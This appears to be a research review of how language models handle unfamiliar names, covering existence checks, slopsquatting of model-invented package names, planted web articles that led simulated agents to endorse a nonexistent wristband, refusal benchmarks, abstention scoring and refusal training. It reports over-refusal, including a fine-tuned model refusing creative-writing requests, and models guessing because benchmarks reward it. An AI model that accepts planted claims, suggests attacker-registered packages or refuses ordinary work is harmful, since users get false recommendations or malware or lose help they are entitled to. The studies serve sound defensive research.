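Steps 2 and 4 conflict because trying more variants of a name makes a program less likely to miss a real person but more likely to merge different people. For example, a search that treats "Jeffery" and "Jeffrey" as the same name would return both of the men named Battle whom Bing confused.

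### Finding nothing

A name with no hits may be invented. It may also belong to something real that nobody has written about online, that is too new for the index, or that sources list under another name. How much an empty result proves depends on how often the search misses real entities:

odds of invention after no hits = odds before the search / share of real entities missed

This assumes that invented names never get a hit. If one in 100 of the names users ask about is invented, the odds that a name is invented are 1 to 99 before the search.

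| Share of real entities that the search misses | Chance that a name with no hits is invented |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (an almost complete registry) | 91% |
| 2% | 34% |
| 20% (perhaps lower-league goalkeepers) | 5% |

An empty search result is strong evidence that an entity doesn't exist if a registry should list it, but weak evidence if the entity is an obscure person. Even a huge collection of text omits some real entities, which is why a few of the names PhantomBench treats as invented seem to exist.

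Software packages come close to the first row of the table. Programmers reuse other people's code by giving an installer the name of a package, which it fetches from a public registry, usually PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. If the registry has no package of that name, the installation fails. Models that write code often suggest packages that don't exist, so researchers have had to build careful existence checks.

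In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) collected about 200,000 replies to programming requests from five models and looked up the package names in both registries. A name counted as absent only if two lookup methods both failed to find it, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. If the methods disagreed or a server returned an error, the name counted as "unknown". Churilov also compared each package's creation date with the time of the model's reply, because a package created afterwards was still an invention when the model suggested it.

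Earlier versions of the study relied on fixed lists of packages from 2025. The new procedure lowered every model's measured rate of invented names by about a fifth. The largest correction came from Python packages that have one name in the registry and another in code, a variation the earlier versions failed to allow for. Another 161 supposedly invented names belonged to packages that already existed when the models suggested them, but most of these packages were missing from the old lists.

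### Invented names that attackers register

A search hit shows only that the name occurs in the index. For example, anyone with an email address can upload a software package to PyPI or npm, and neither reviews first uploads. An attacker can therefore collect package names that models tend to invent and register malicious code under them. The next time a model suggests one of those names, the lookup succeeds and the installer fetches the attacker's code. Security researchers call this *slopsquatting*.

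The main study of invented packages, by Spracklen and colleagues, covered 16 models from 2023 and 2024. According to *PackMonitor* (2026), 19.7% of the packages those models recommended did not exist, and there were 205,474 distinct invented names. Churilov repeated the study with the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and found that they invented 3.6–5.0% of package mentions. 104 invented names were common to all five models, so a malicious package published under one of those names could reach users of several companies' products.

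Attackers don't seem to have exploited this much so far. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1%, and one carried malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers or defenders may have registered some of them to reserve the names. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for most of that time. There was no detectable rise in registrations, though the test could have detected only a large one. Older packages may be a bigger worry, because the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

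A name can also lead to the wrong package when no malware is involved. In *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026), half of the names that a detector flagged as hallucinations were already on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, including "faiss" and "haystack". A rule-based check missed them, but a classifier that used the name and the package's registry data caught them. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) gives the example of "langchain" in the Ruby registry, which appears unrelated to the official project. The official package is called "langchainrb".

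These lookalikes fail at step 4, because the package exists but isn't the one the user needs. The registry entry alone can't show whether a package is the right one. A link from the official project's website would be better evidence, and a creation date after the model's training cutoff would be a reason for suspicion.

### Planted articles

Web pages are even easier to publish than packages. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from China in which paid services published many promotional articles about a smart wristband that did not exist. Several AI assistants then recommended it as a top choice.

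Yu and colleagues studied the same problem on a simulated web, using 540 false claims about invented entities, such as the "Xiaomi Smart Band Rowan", supposedly released in 2022. In the main experiment, six copies of a model discussed each claim for ten rounds. One copy had instructions to promote the claim, and the other five did not. In each round the copies searched the simulated web, exchanged messages and updated their private notes. The promoter also published an article, as did any other copy that accepted the claim.

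The ten models tested accepted 0–9% of the claims when shown nothing else. After the discussions, the copies without instructions accepted 34–96%, depending on the model and on which copies could exchange messages. Web search caused most of the increase. For Qwen3-8B, search alone led to 85% acceptance, compared with 28% for messages alone.

For 260 of the claims, Yu and colleagues then asked each of the five copies for three recommendations in the relevant category. In one condition, the model could use only what it had seen during the discussion. In the other, it had that information plus the results of a new search it ran using the recommendation question. The table gives the percentage of answers that included the nonexistent entity.

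| Model | Earlier information only | With a new search added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.3 | 13.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.6 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.5 | 30.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.0 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.8 | 72.6 |

Searching again helped a little, but the model kept its old notes and searched the same simulated web, which still contained the planted articles. The experiment therefore shows that repeating a search in a contaminated source is a poor safeguard. It didn't test what would happen if the model consulted an independent source, such as Xiaomi's own list of products.

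The Rowan trial shows how one fabrication can produce several search hits. In the first round, a copy of GPT-5.5 found the promoter's article and two pages about other Xiaomi wristbands. It replied that it was uncertain because it had too little independent evidence. In the next round, its search returned the promoter's article and two articles by other copies in the discussion. GPT-5.5 accepted the claim and published its own article. A program that counts hits would register growing support, although all of it comes from one source.

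Qwen3-8B accepted 88% of the claims even when only one of its ten search results was fabricated, and at least 98% when five or more were. Stronger models were harder to fool when a weaker model wrote the articles. Claude Opus 5 accepted 10% of a sample of claims when Qwen3-8B wrote the articles promoting them, and 47% of the full set when another copy of Opus wrote them.

A general warning to judge independently and assess its sources only reduced Qwen3-8B's acceptance of invented claims from 84% to 80%. Telling the model that the specific claim was false reduced acceptance to 28%, but someone must first discover that the claim was invented.

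In most of these tests, the models received only the titles and short excerpts of three search results in each round. Assistants that can read whole pages and choose their own searches might do better, so the percentages don't apply directly to commercial products.

### Pages that don't contain the answer

Even when every page is trustworthy and about the right entity, the model has to detect when the requested fact is missing. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this by starting with questions that leading models could answer from a supplied text, then altering the question or the text. Some changes removed a necessary fact, such as the name of a company's chief executive. Others introduced a contradiction, an ambiguity or a false assumption. The models could answer or refuse by choosing a code for the reason, and a refusal counted as correct only if the reason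 was right.

With one document, the best model was Claude Sonnet 4, which refused correctly in 73.0% of the cases where it should have refused. With several documents, which is closer to a real search, it did so in only 36.1% of cases, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, did so in 47.4%. In the single-document test, GPT-4o rarely missed a necessary refusal, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered.

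These overall figures probably understate how well models notice a missing fact, because missing information was the easiest problem for them to identify. But Muhamed and colleagues found that models used "missing information" as a catch-all reason, often choosing it when the real problem was ambiguity, which may explain part of that success. For the question about Abe Lincoln, a model might correctly refuse but tell the user that no birthplace is available, when it would be more useful to ask which Lincoln they meant.

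*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models that could search for themselves. Each of its 889 questions requires several steps, one of which has no valid answer because the fact is unknown, the question rests on a false premise, or necessary context is missing. The models had no instructions about refusing and could make up to eight searches in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Asking for clarification or correcting the false premise counted as a correct refusal.

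Searching lowered the rate of correct refusals for nine of the ten models. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 28.5% to 25.2%, and Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 39.6% to 26.8%. Only Qwen3.5-397B's rate rose, from 41.4% to 42.9%, which was the best result. The age of the Wikipedia copy doesn't seem to explain the low scores, since a version that matched the questions raised Qwen's result by only 1.6 percentage points.

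The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 gave an unsupported answer to 73% of the questions, while Qwen3.6-27B used up its searches without replying to 55% of them. Even when a retrieved document had already exposed the flaw in the question, the models searched further and then answered anyway in 16–42% of such trials, depending on the model. When models refused, they gave the right reason at least 85% of the time, so the main difficulty was deciding to refuse.

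Models correctly refused 1–12% of questions with missing context, the lowest scores of the three types. These questions are also the most similar to a question about a shared name, because a model can pick a plausible meaning and answer without telling the user. But there were only 86 of them, and Xie and colleagues had switched off the models' reasoning modes, which may have lowered the scores.

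### Error rates with search on and off

Both benchmarks use questions designed to cause errors. Developers have figures for more ordinary use, but the published ones are incomplete. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* covers the GPT-5 models of 2025. With browsing available, 4.5% of the reasoning version's claims were incorrect, and about 5% of its replies contained at least one major error. For the faster version, the figures were 9.6% and about 12%.

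OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) compared a newer model with its predecessors, with and without web access, and reported reductions in the hallucination rate.

| Test | With the web | Without the web |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, law, finance and similar fields | 26.8% | 19.7% |
| Conversations that users had flagged for factual errors | 22.5% | 9.6% |

The new model improved more when it could use the web, but these figures don't show how much the web helped. If the earlier rates in the first row were 10% with the web and 20% without it, the new ones would be about 7% and 16%. If both earlier rates were 15%, the new ones would be about 11% and 12%. The published reductions fit both cases, but the web would make a large difference in the first and almost none in the second.

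OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports a larger improvement, with GPT-5.6 Sol making roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts. It does not separate the results by whether the model searched.

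## Choosing between an answer, a vaguer answer and a refusal

A probe might give Leo Barnhorst a low familiarity score, and a search might find no page with his birthplace, but some rule still has to turn that evidence into a reply. A model can lack such a rule. In Brzezinka's second study, the largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models carried a familiarity signal but never declined to answer.

### The threshold rule

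Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a way of scoring tests that also gives a rule for when to answer. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where the tester chooses t between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

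This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so the model should answer if it is more than t confident and abstain if it is less. A wrong answer loses 1 point when t = 0.5 and 9 points when t = 0.9.

| Chance that the answer is right | Average score, t = 0 | Average score, t = 0.5 | Average score, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −5.00 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.40 | −2.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

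A model with a 70% chance of naming the right birthplace should answer under the middle rule and abstain under the strict one. The t = 0 column is ordinary accuracy, which does not penalize wrong answers. Under that rule, even a blind guess at a stranger's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, more than abstaining does.

The rule requires the probability p that this particular answer is right, which a familiarity score doesn't measure. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, recognised Andrej Karpathy's name but still credited him with the wrong paper. The rule also doesn't correct a bad estimate of p. Someone still has to choose the threshold t, and the right choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up meaning for an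 acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers trace this behaviour to two stages of model development.

The first is *pretraining*, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Suppose that text states 1,000 birthdays, and 200 of them belong to people whose birthday appears only once. A method due to Alan Turing uses the share of one-off items to estimate how much remains unseen. By that estimate, about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind would belong to people whose birthday was not in the training text. A model that imitates the text well will state birthdays for such people about as often, and it will nearly always get them wrong. Kalai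 and colleagues prove that, apart from small correction terms, a pretrained model's hallucination rate on arbitrary facts is at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once. Two of them had published an earlier form of the result, without questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

The proof compares writing statements with judging them. Anyone can turn a language model into a judge by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The model's rate of false statements then satisfies

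error rate ≥ 2 × (judging error rate) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid replies, E is the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the frequencies in the text. For a birthday, V is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and E is 364, so V/E is tiny. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict the text better by rescaling its probabilities. If the judge can't tell right dates from wrong ones and is wrong half the time, the error rate comes close to 100%. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would predict text very poorly.

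This is a lower bound, and the real rate can be much higher, since a model may fail to learn even a fact it has seen several times. Kalai and colleagues also note that models are notorious for inventing the titles of research papers. One-off facts don't explain this, since a title tends to appear in many places, such as CVs and journal references. They suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles compared with a database.

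The second stage covers everything after pretraining, when developers could teach the model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers care about discourage this. They reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies from 1 to 10, and under its instructions an honest "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, lower than a reply with factual errors, which could score 5 or 6. The incentive to guess is clearest in multiple-choice tests. As *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes, a random pick among four options earns 0.25 on average, while abstaining earns nothing.

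On SimpleQA's factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. The older model has the higher accuracy but the lower score when wrong answers are penalized. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains, so o4-mini scores −56 points per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5. Declining every question would have scored zero, more than either model did.

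### Telling the model the penalty

Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, which they call an *open rubric*. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when they do. In 2026 they tried this on SimpleQA with four models, with and without a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree.

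In the next table, the figure before each arrow is for the model alone, and the figure after it is for the model with the safeguard. The first two columns come from questions that didn't mention scoring, and the share of wrong answers is calculated from the published scores. For the last column, the questions stated a rule equivalent to t = 0.5.

| Model | Right answers (%) | Wrong answers (%) | Points per 100 questions, rule stated |
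|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 14 → 17 |

The safeguard removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers and improved every score under the stated rule, yet a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. Stating the rule also helped without the safeguard. Grok 4 scored 22 points per 100 questions when the question stated the rule, but would have scored only 2 under the same penalty if it had not been told the rule.

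The models did worse as the stated threshold t increased. They abstained more, but still answered far too often. At t = 0.75 and t = 0.9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that declined every question would have beaten them.

### Is guessing really a matter of incentives?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) argues that rewarding "I don't know" only teaches a model another pattern of words. On this account, a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, always computes a next token and has no mechanism for withholding one. Its probabilities reflect how well a continuation fits the patterns in its training text, not whether the continuation is true. Where that text is sparse, as it is for obscure entities, the model produces something plausible. The paper concludes that only an outside component can eliminate hallucination,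 and reports that its "Licensing Oracle" does so by comparing each proposed claim with a structured database and forcing the model to abstain if the claim fails the check.

Part of this objection is weak. "I don't know" is a sequence of tokens like any other, so a model that has to write something can still abstain. It also matters little that abstention is a learned pattern, provided that the right circumstances trigger it, as they did when Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name Michael Batkin's sport. Kalai and colleagues add that a system that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Their proof that errors are unavoidable covers only models that match the statistics of their training text, and later training can move a model away from those statistics. In a talk with the same title as their paper, *Why Language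 Models Hallucinate*, one of the researchers said that later training could in principle eliminate hallucination.

The stronger part is that a model can be confident without knowledge. A model that answers "Portland" every time assigns that answer a high probability but has no knowledge of Brenda Johnston, and no scoring rule will enable it to detect the difference. An outside database would, if it covered her, but few cover lower-league goalkeepers. OpenAI doesn't present better scoring as a complete cure either. Its summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, calls hallucination a fundamental challenge for all large language models.

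It is also unclear how much changing benchmarks would achieve. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* argues that this would directly alter what a model learns only where developers also train on the benchmark, and that the rest of the improvement must come from training for honesty. Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely mention a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot something, so a model that follows stated penalties perfectly may still misjudge the stakes of an ordinary question.

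### Teaching a model to refuse

R-Tuning, a 2023 method, gave refusal training its basic form. The developer first finds questions that the model can't answer, then trains it to express uncertainty about them. The first step matters because the right training example depends on which facts the model has. "I don't know" is a good reply to a question about an obscure footballer if the model has no facts about him, but a false refusal if it has the facts to answer.

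Reinforcement learning can also teach a model when to abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that rewards "I don't know". This is another form of the threshold rule: if a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and abstaining 0.3, a model does best by answering only when it is more than 30% confident. Moderate rewards for abstaining reduced the number of wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. However, the experiments included a set of maths problems, and learning when to abstain on those may not teach a model to recognise unfamiliar names.

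### What happens when training goes beyond the model's knowledge

Ordinary *fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, can undo this work. If the examples contain facts the model never learned in pretraining, they may teach it to assert things it has no basis for, and they can also damage what it already knew.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, measured this damage with invented people to control exactly what the model had seen. Each person had a birth year, a death year, a degree subject and a university. The researchers first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts about some of these people, then fine-tuned it to answer questions, using known facts for three of the attributes and unknown facts for the fourth. Its accuracy on the fourth attribute fell by more than half for other people whose facts it had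 already learned. Accuracy on the other three attributes and on real entities also fell, but by less.

The mix of known and unknown facts within a type of question mattered more than the total amount of new material. For example, when the training questions about degree subjects covered both kinds of fact, accuracy declined slowly until the unknown ones dominated. Even a small number of these questions seriously harmed accuracy if they covered only unknown facts.

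Dang and colleagues found that training on unknown facts made the model attend less to the person's name and rely more on the surrounding words. This fits Ferrando and colleagues' finding that Gemma's fact-extracting attention heads attend less to unknown names. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored much of the attention and reduced the errors. The errors spread mainly to questions that shared words with the training questions, whether or not they were similar in meaning.

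*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) treats hallucination as forgetting, where a model gets wrong a fact it once knew. This differs from inventing a biography for someone the model knows nothing about. The paper trains a model on a mixture of facts the model recalls reliably and facts it doesn't have, then tests it on other facts that it used to recall reliably.

### Training only on what the model knows

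Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tried to remove the cause by rewriting the training replies. Their method, Recall Rewrite, works in four steps:

1. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, splits each training reply into separate claims.
2. It writes five questions about each factual claim, and the model that is to be trained answers each question twice.
3. The claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one.
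4. GPT-5-mini rewrites the reply without the unknown claims. If too little remains, it writes a refusal.

They applied this to 3,468 training examples for the base version of Qwen3-4B and found that 79% of the factual claims were within the model's knowledge. They compared the result with ordinary fine-tuning on the original replies. One test used requests for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages. The other, WildHalu, used questions about 500 entities of many kinds, about half of them without Wikipedia pages.

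| Test and training | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, ordinary | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 |
| Biographies, Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 |
| WildHalu, ordinary | 2 | 8,059 | 2,460 |
| WildHalu, Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | 1,160 |

The last column is calculated from the published percentages. On biographies, the method removed about 7,000 unsupported claims and lost 2,500 supported ones. If all claims matter equally, this is an improvement when a false claim does more than about a third as much harm as a true claim does good. On WildHalu, the method lost more supported claims than it removed unsupported ones, so a false claim would have to do about one and a half times as much harm as a true claim does good. Whether the training is suitable therefore depends on the use.

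Becker and colleagues' headline score on biographies rose from 34 to 76 out of 100. The gain looks larger on this score because it counts a refusal as a perfect answer, and the model refused half of the questions.

False refusals rose sharply in the model trained with Recall Rewrite. UnknownBench contains equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so both error rates can be calculated from the published results. On questions about invented concepts, the model refused 66% of those it should have refused, up from 44%, but also about 27% of those it should have answered, up from 12%. On another part of the benchmark, which puts invented things into real search queries, correct refusals rose from 51% to 79% and false ones from about 24% to 47%. The model also refused requests that weren't factual questions. In a test of following instructions, it refused 30 of 541 requests, most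 of them for creative writing.

In another experiment, Becker and colleagues separated the effect of the facts from that of the refusals by building three training sets with the same questions and the same 302 refusals, varying only the share of factual claims within the model's knowledge.

| Known claims in the training replies | Refusals on 500 biographies | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|
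| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The same refusal examples had almost no effect when half of the claims in the other replies were unknown to the model. A developer who adds some "I don't know" examples to an ordinary training set may therefore see little benefit. The experiment covers only one small model. The method also needs many calls to a stronger model, which would be expensive for the much larger training sets that companies use.

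### A vaguer answer

A model that refuses to answer withholds even the partial knowledge it has. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) examines a third option that people often use, which is to give a vaguer answer. Someone who has only a rough idea who Allan Peiper is can call him a cyclist, or an Australian, without naming the state he was born in. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers give as much information as the conversation needs but assert only what they have grounds for. When the two aims conflict, a speaker can retreat to a more general claim.

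The threshold rule also applies to this case. Suppose "Portland" is 30% likely to be right and "somewhere in the United States" is 95% likely, and naming the right country is worth 0.3 points because it is less informative.

| Reply | Average score if an error costs 1 | Average score if an error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|
| "Portland" | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| "Somewhere in the United States" | 0.24 | −0.17 |
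| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

The vaguer reply is best under the mild penalty, and abstaining is best under the severe one. A benchmark that accepts only the exact city would give the vaguer reply no credit, so it discourages vaguer replies as well as abstention.

Srinivas and colleagues asked whether models already have what they need to fall back on a vaguer answer. They used the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on a public text collection, the Pile. They took about 4,500 examples from a collection of Wikipedia facts, covering eight relations such as a person's birthplace and the location of a company's headquarters. For each example, another model invented names in a similar style and wrote ten more general answers, such as "his hometown" or "a region in his country". In a sample, the typical real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times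 in the Pile, depending on the relation, and the typical invented name appeared at most twice.

They then trained two probes. The first read activations at the end of the name and predicted whether the entity was real or invented. Its AUROC was over 0.90 in models with more than two billion parameters, and it worked best in layers just before the middle. The second read activations just before the answer and predicted whether the answer would be specific or general. It was no better than chance in the early layers but became accurate in the later ones, where it was more accurate for the 12-billion-parameter model than for one with 1.4 billion.

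The models thus carried a signal about the name and a signal about the kind of answer to come, but the first had little influence on the second. They overwhelmingly completed the sentence with something specific, whether the name was real or invented. These specific answers were often right for real names but could not be right for invented ones.

Srinivas and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assigned to two prewritten answers, one specific and wrong, the other general and true. They did this to rule out the possibility that a model gives a specific answer only because it started one by chance and then had to continue it. The smaller models favoured the general answer, while the larger ones favoured the specific answer. Longer descriptions of the person strengthened the preference for specific answers, even though the added text didn't contain the fact needed to answer. The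 researchers suggest that larger models have learned more of the style of news and encyclopedia articles, which usually give specific details.

These results show what pretraining alone produces. The Pythia models, which date from 2023, were not trained to answer users' questions, decline or hedge, so chat models may behave differently. The comparison of ready-made answers is also biased against vague ones, because people rarely write phrases like "was born in his hometown". A language model, DeepSeek-R1 32B, labelled the answers of only two of the Pythia models. Its labels agreed with those of human annotators about 91% of the time.

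Giving a vaguer answer is also risky when the entity may not exist. Calling Roman Lewandowicz "a Polish footballer" is vaguer than naming a club, but it is still false. A model could also guess "Australian" from the sound of a surname, and the answer would look cautious. A general answer is worth giving only if the model has evidence for it beyond the name or says that it is guessing.

### What developers ask of their models

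OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. The first version, from 2024, listed "Express uncertainty" as a default behaviour, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a post on the blog thezvi. The December 2025 version ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, according to Kalai and colleagues. The Spec also sets defaults on honesty and factuality. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests of how well models follow the Spec.

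The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* distinguishes fixed rules from defaults that users or developers can override. Such a default would suit questions the model is uncertain about, since the operator of a pub quiz, unlike a hospital, wants a best guess.

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, call the company's ranking vague. It orders the three outcomes but doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than none, so it doesn't settle whether a model should give an answer that is 70% likely to be right. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a more definite measure, a net score that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Under this score, which is equivalent to t = 0.5, the model should give the 70% answer whether the question is about a footballer's birthplace or the capacity of a lift.

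## Whether the check belongs in the model or in the system around it

The model can apply a rule such as "answer only if you are more than 50% sure" while writing its reply, or separate software can apply it to the model's inputs and outputs. The choice affects which gaps in the model's knowledge the check can catch, what it costs and who can build it.

### One question, three designs

Take the question "Where was Leo Barnhorst born?", about the obscure basketball player from the steering experiments.

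In the *model-alone* design, the model chooses whether to answer, decline or, if it has a search tool, search, and nothing outside the model checks that choice. Gemma 2 has an internal signal for unfamiliar names, but it still answered "Berlin, Germany" when asked about one.

With *fixed search*, software looks up Leo Barnhorst whatever the model would have done, and adds the results to the prompt. The model can then copy his birthplace if the results give it, but it may copy another player's if that is the only one they give. The software can also search after the model writes a draft and remove claims it can't confirm.

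A *gate* is a component that decides, before the model writes an answer, whether the model should answer, search or abstain. The model processes the question, and a probe computes a familiarity score from its activations. If Barnhorst scores 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, the software searches, and if it finds no birthplace, it can instruct the model to say so. Michael Jordan might score 0.95, so the model would answer from memory.

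### What outside software adds

Software can look up facts that the model never learned. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) measured how much this helps with questions about the video game Minecraft. The search tool covered a 31 March 2025 copy of the game's wiki, which contained the answers to 700 questions. Another 300 questions were about things that had no wiki page until later, such as copper horse armour.

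For those 300, a reply counted as correct only if it stated that the model lacked the answer. When asked how many armour points copper horse armour provides (the right answer is 4), Gemma 4 31B replied that the text listed only other materials. Qwen3 32B replied that there was no such item, so it would provide 0 points. Without search, Llama 3.3 70B made up an answer of 8.

Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models, some both with and without reasoning. On average, the models correctly abstained on 17.1% of the unanswerable questions without search and 56.4% when software ran one search per question. Accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 24.3% to 68.5%. In 33 of the 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting, models with search both abstained correctly more often and attempted more of the answerable questions.

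Trust-Align 3B, a model fine-tuned to abstain, correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compares three methods: training the answering model through reinforcement learning, adding a learned answer selector, and adding a filter based on calibrated confidence. In its clearest result, the selector answered more trivia questions than the filter and made fewer errors among its answers. The paper doesn't treat this as evidence of reliable abstention on other kinds of questions.

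Giving the model more control over the search also had a drawback. Thakur and colleagues let models judge whether the first results were sufficient and request up to two more rounds. Correct abstention fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed (69.3%). In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a "Sulfur Cube" after one search, but after searching further it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes. The models' decisions may not have caused the drop, because further rounds also add text, and retrieving ten passages at once instead of five reduced correct abstention too.

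These results come from a single game. The prompt also contained no warning that the game might have changed since the models were trained, and adding one might have prevented some of the false denials.

Outside software is also easier to correct and inspect. If a developer adds a page about copper horse armour to the index, the system can use it for the next question without retraining the model. The software can also record each familiarity score, search and retrieved page, so if a user complains about a false biography, the developer can see whether the gate let the question through, the search failed or the model misread a good page. A model that decides alone leaves no comparable record, and its explanation of what it knew may be wrong.

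A gate can also use a signal that doesn't affect the model's behaviour, such as the familiarity signal in the Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models that never declined to answer. Brzezinka found that for Bielik and Qwen3, this signal helped predict errors even after he accounted for page views and type of entity, so it gives a gate information that a popularity threshold lacks.

But abstaining on low scores would still have left high error rates. Brzezinka ranked entities by familiarity and calculated the error rate at every cut-off. Averaged across cut-offs, the largest Bielik model's error rate was 70%, compared with 84% when it answered about every entity. For Qwen3-14B, the average was 92%, compared with 98%. Most of these entities were obscure, and the models knew so little about them that they made many errors even on the more familiar ones. In such cases a gate is more useful for deciding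 when to search than for deciding which answers to trust.

### Where search is not enough

Jung and Gonen consider whether web search already solves the problem that PhantomBench measures. They observed informally that commercial chatbots often search before answering, and that this often helps them abstain when asked about invented names, probably because the search finds nothing. But they give three reasons why models still need to recognise gaps in their own knowledge.

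First, even if a search for a rare term returns some matches, a model that learned little about the term in training may make up an explanation. Search may also work less well in languages other than English. If it finds too few pages about a real entity, the model may wrongly decline to describe it. Finally, some organisations can't let a model search, because the question is confidential or they lack the resources. Jung and Gonen point out that mistakes often matter most in these restricted settings, such as health care and national security.

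The third reason is the strongest argument for a check that works without search, but the check doesn't have to be the model's own judgement. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers could add a gate that reads the model's activations without sending patients' details elsewhere. It could also search a private collection of documents. If the model lacked a fact about a rare disease and no document in the collection covered it, neither the gate nor the search could supply it, so the system would have to abstain.

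A check on the question misses names that first appear in the answer. Software can check the finished text, but Obeso and colleagues note that one sentence can contain tens of claims, each of which needs several searches and calls to a language model.

Their own probes avoid this extra work by scoring each token as the model writes it. But they target invented names, dates and citations, so they may miss a false connection between two real things. If the model writes that a real goalkeeper played for a real club he never joined, there is no invented name to find.

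The stronger version of these probes makes small changes to the model, so the check is not fully separate from it. The changes did little harm when training included a suitable penalty for altering the model's output. In comparisons judged by GPT-4.1, the modified Llama 3.1 8B won 52.8% of the time against the original. Obeso and colleagues also noticed that some versions trained with a very light penalty became more likely to admit uncertainty. They didn't measure this systematically, but it suggests that training a detector into a model might also make the model more cautious.

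### Using uncertainty to control the search

A model that can search no longer has to hold every fact in its weights, but something still has to decide when the model's memory is good enough, when to stop searching and what to do if a web page contradicts what the model learned in training. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that these decisions depend on *metacognition*, which they define as the ability to be aware of one's own uncertainty and act on it.

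Without information about the model's uncertainty, the surrounding software must rely on crude rules, such as searching for every question about a person. Yona and colleagues propose that a model's expression of uncertainty should guide the software, which could then be simpler. If the model is unsure where Barnhorst was born, the software searches. If a search returns a page that describes Michael Jordan as a chess player, the model's confidence that he played basketball is a reason to doubt the page.

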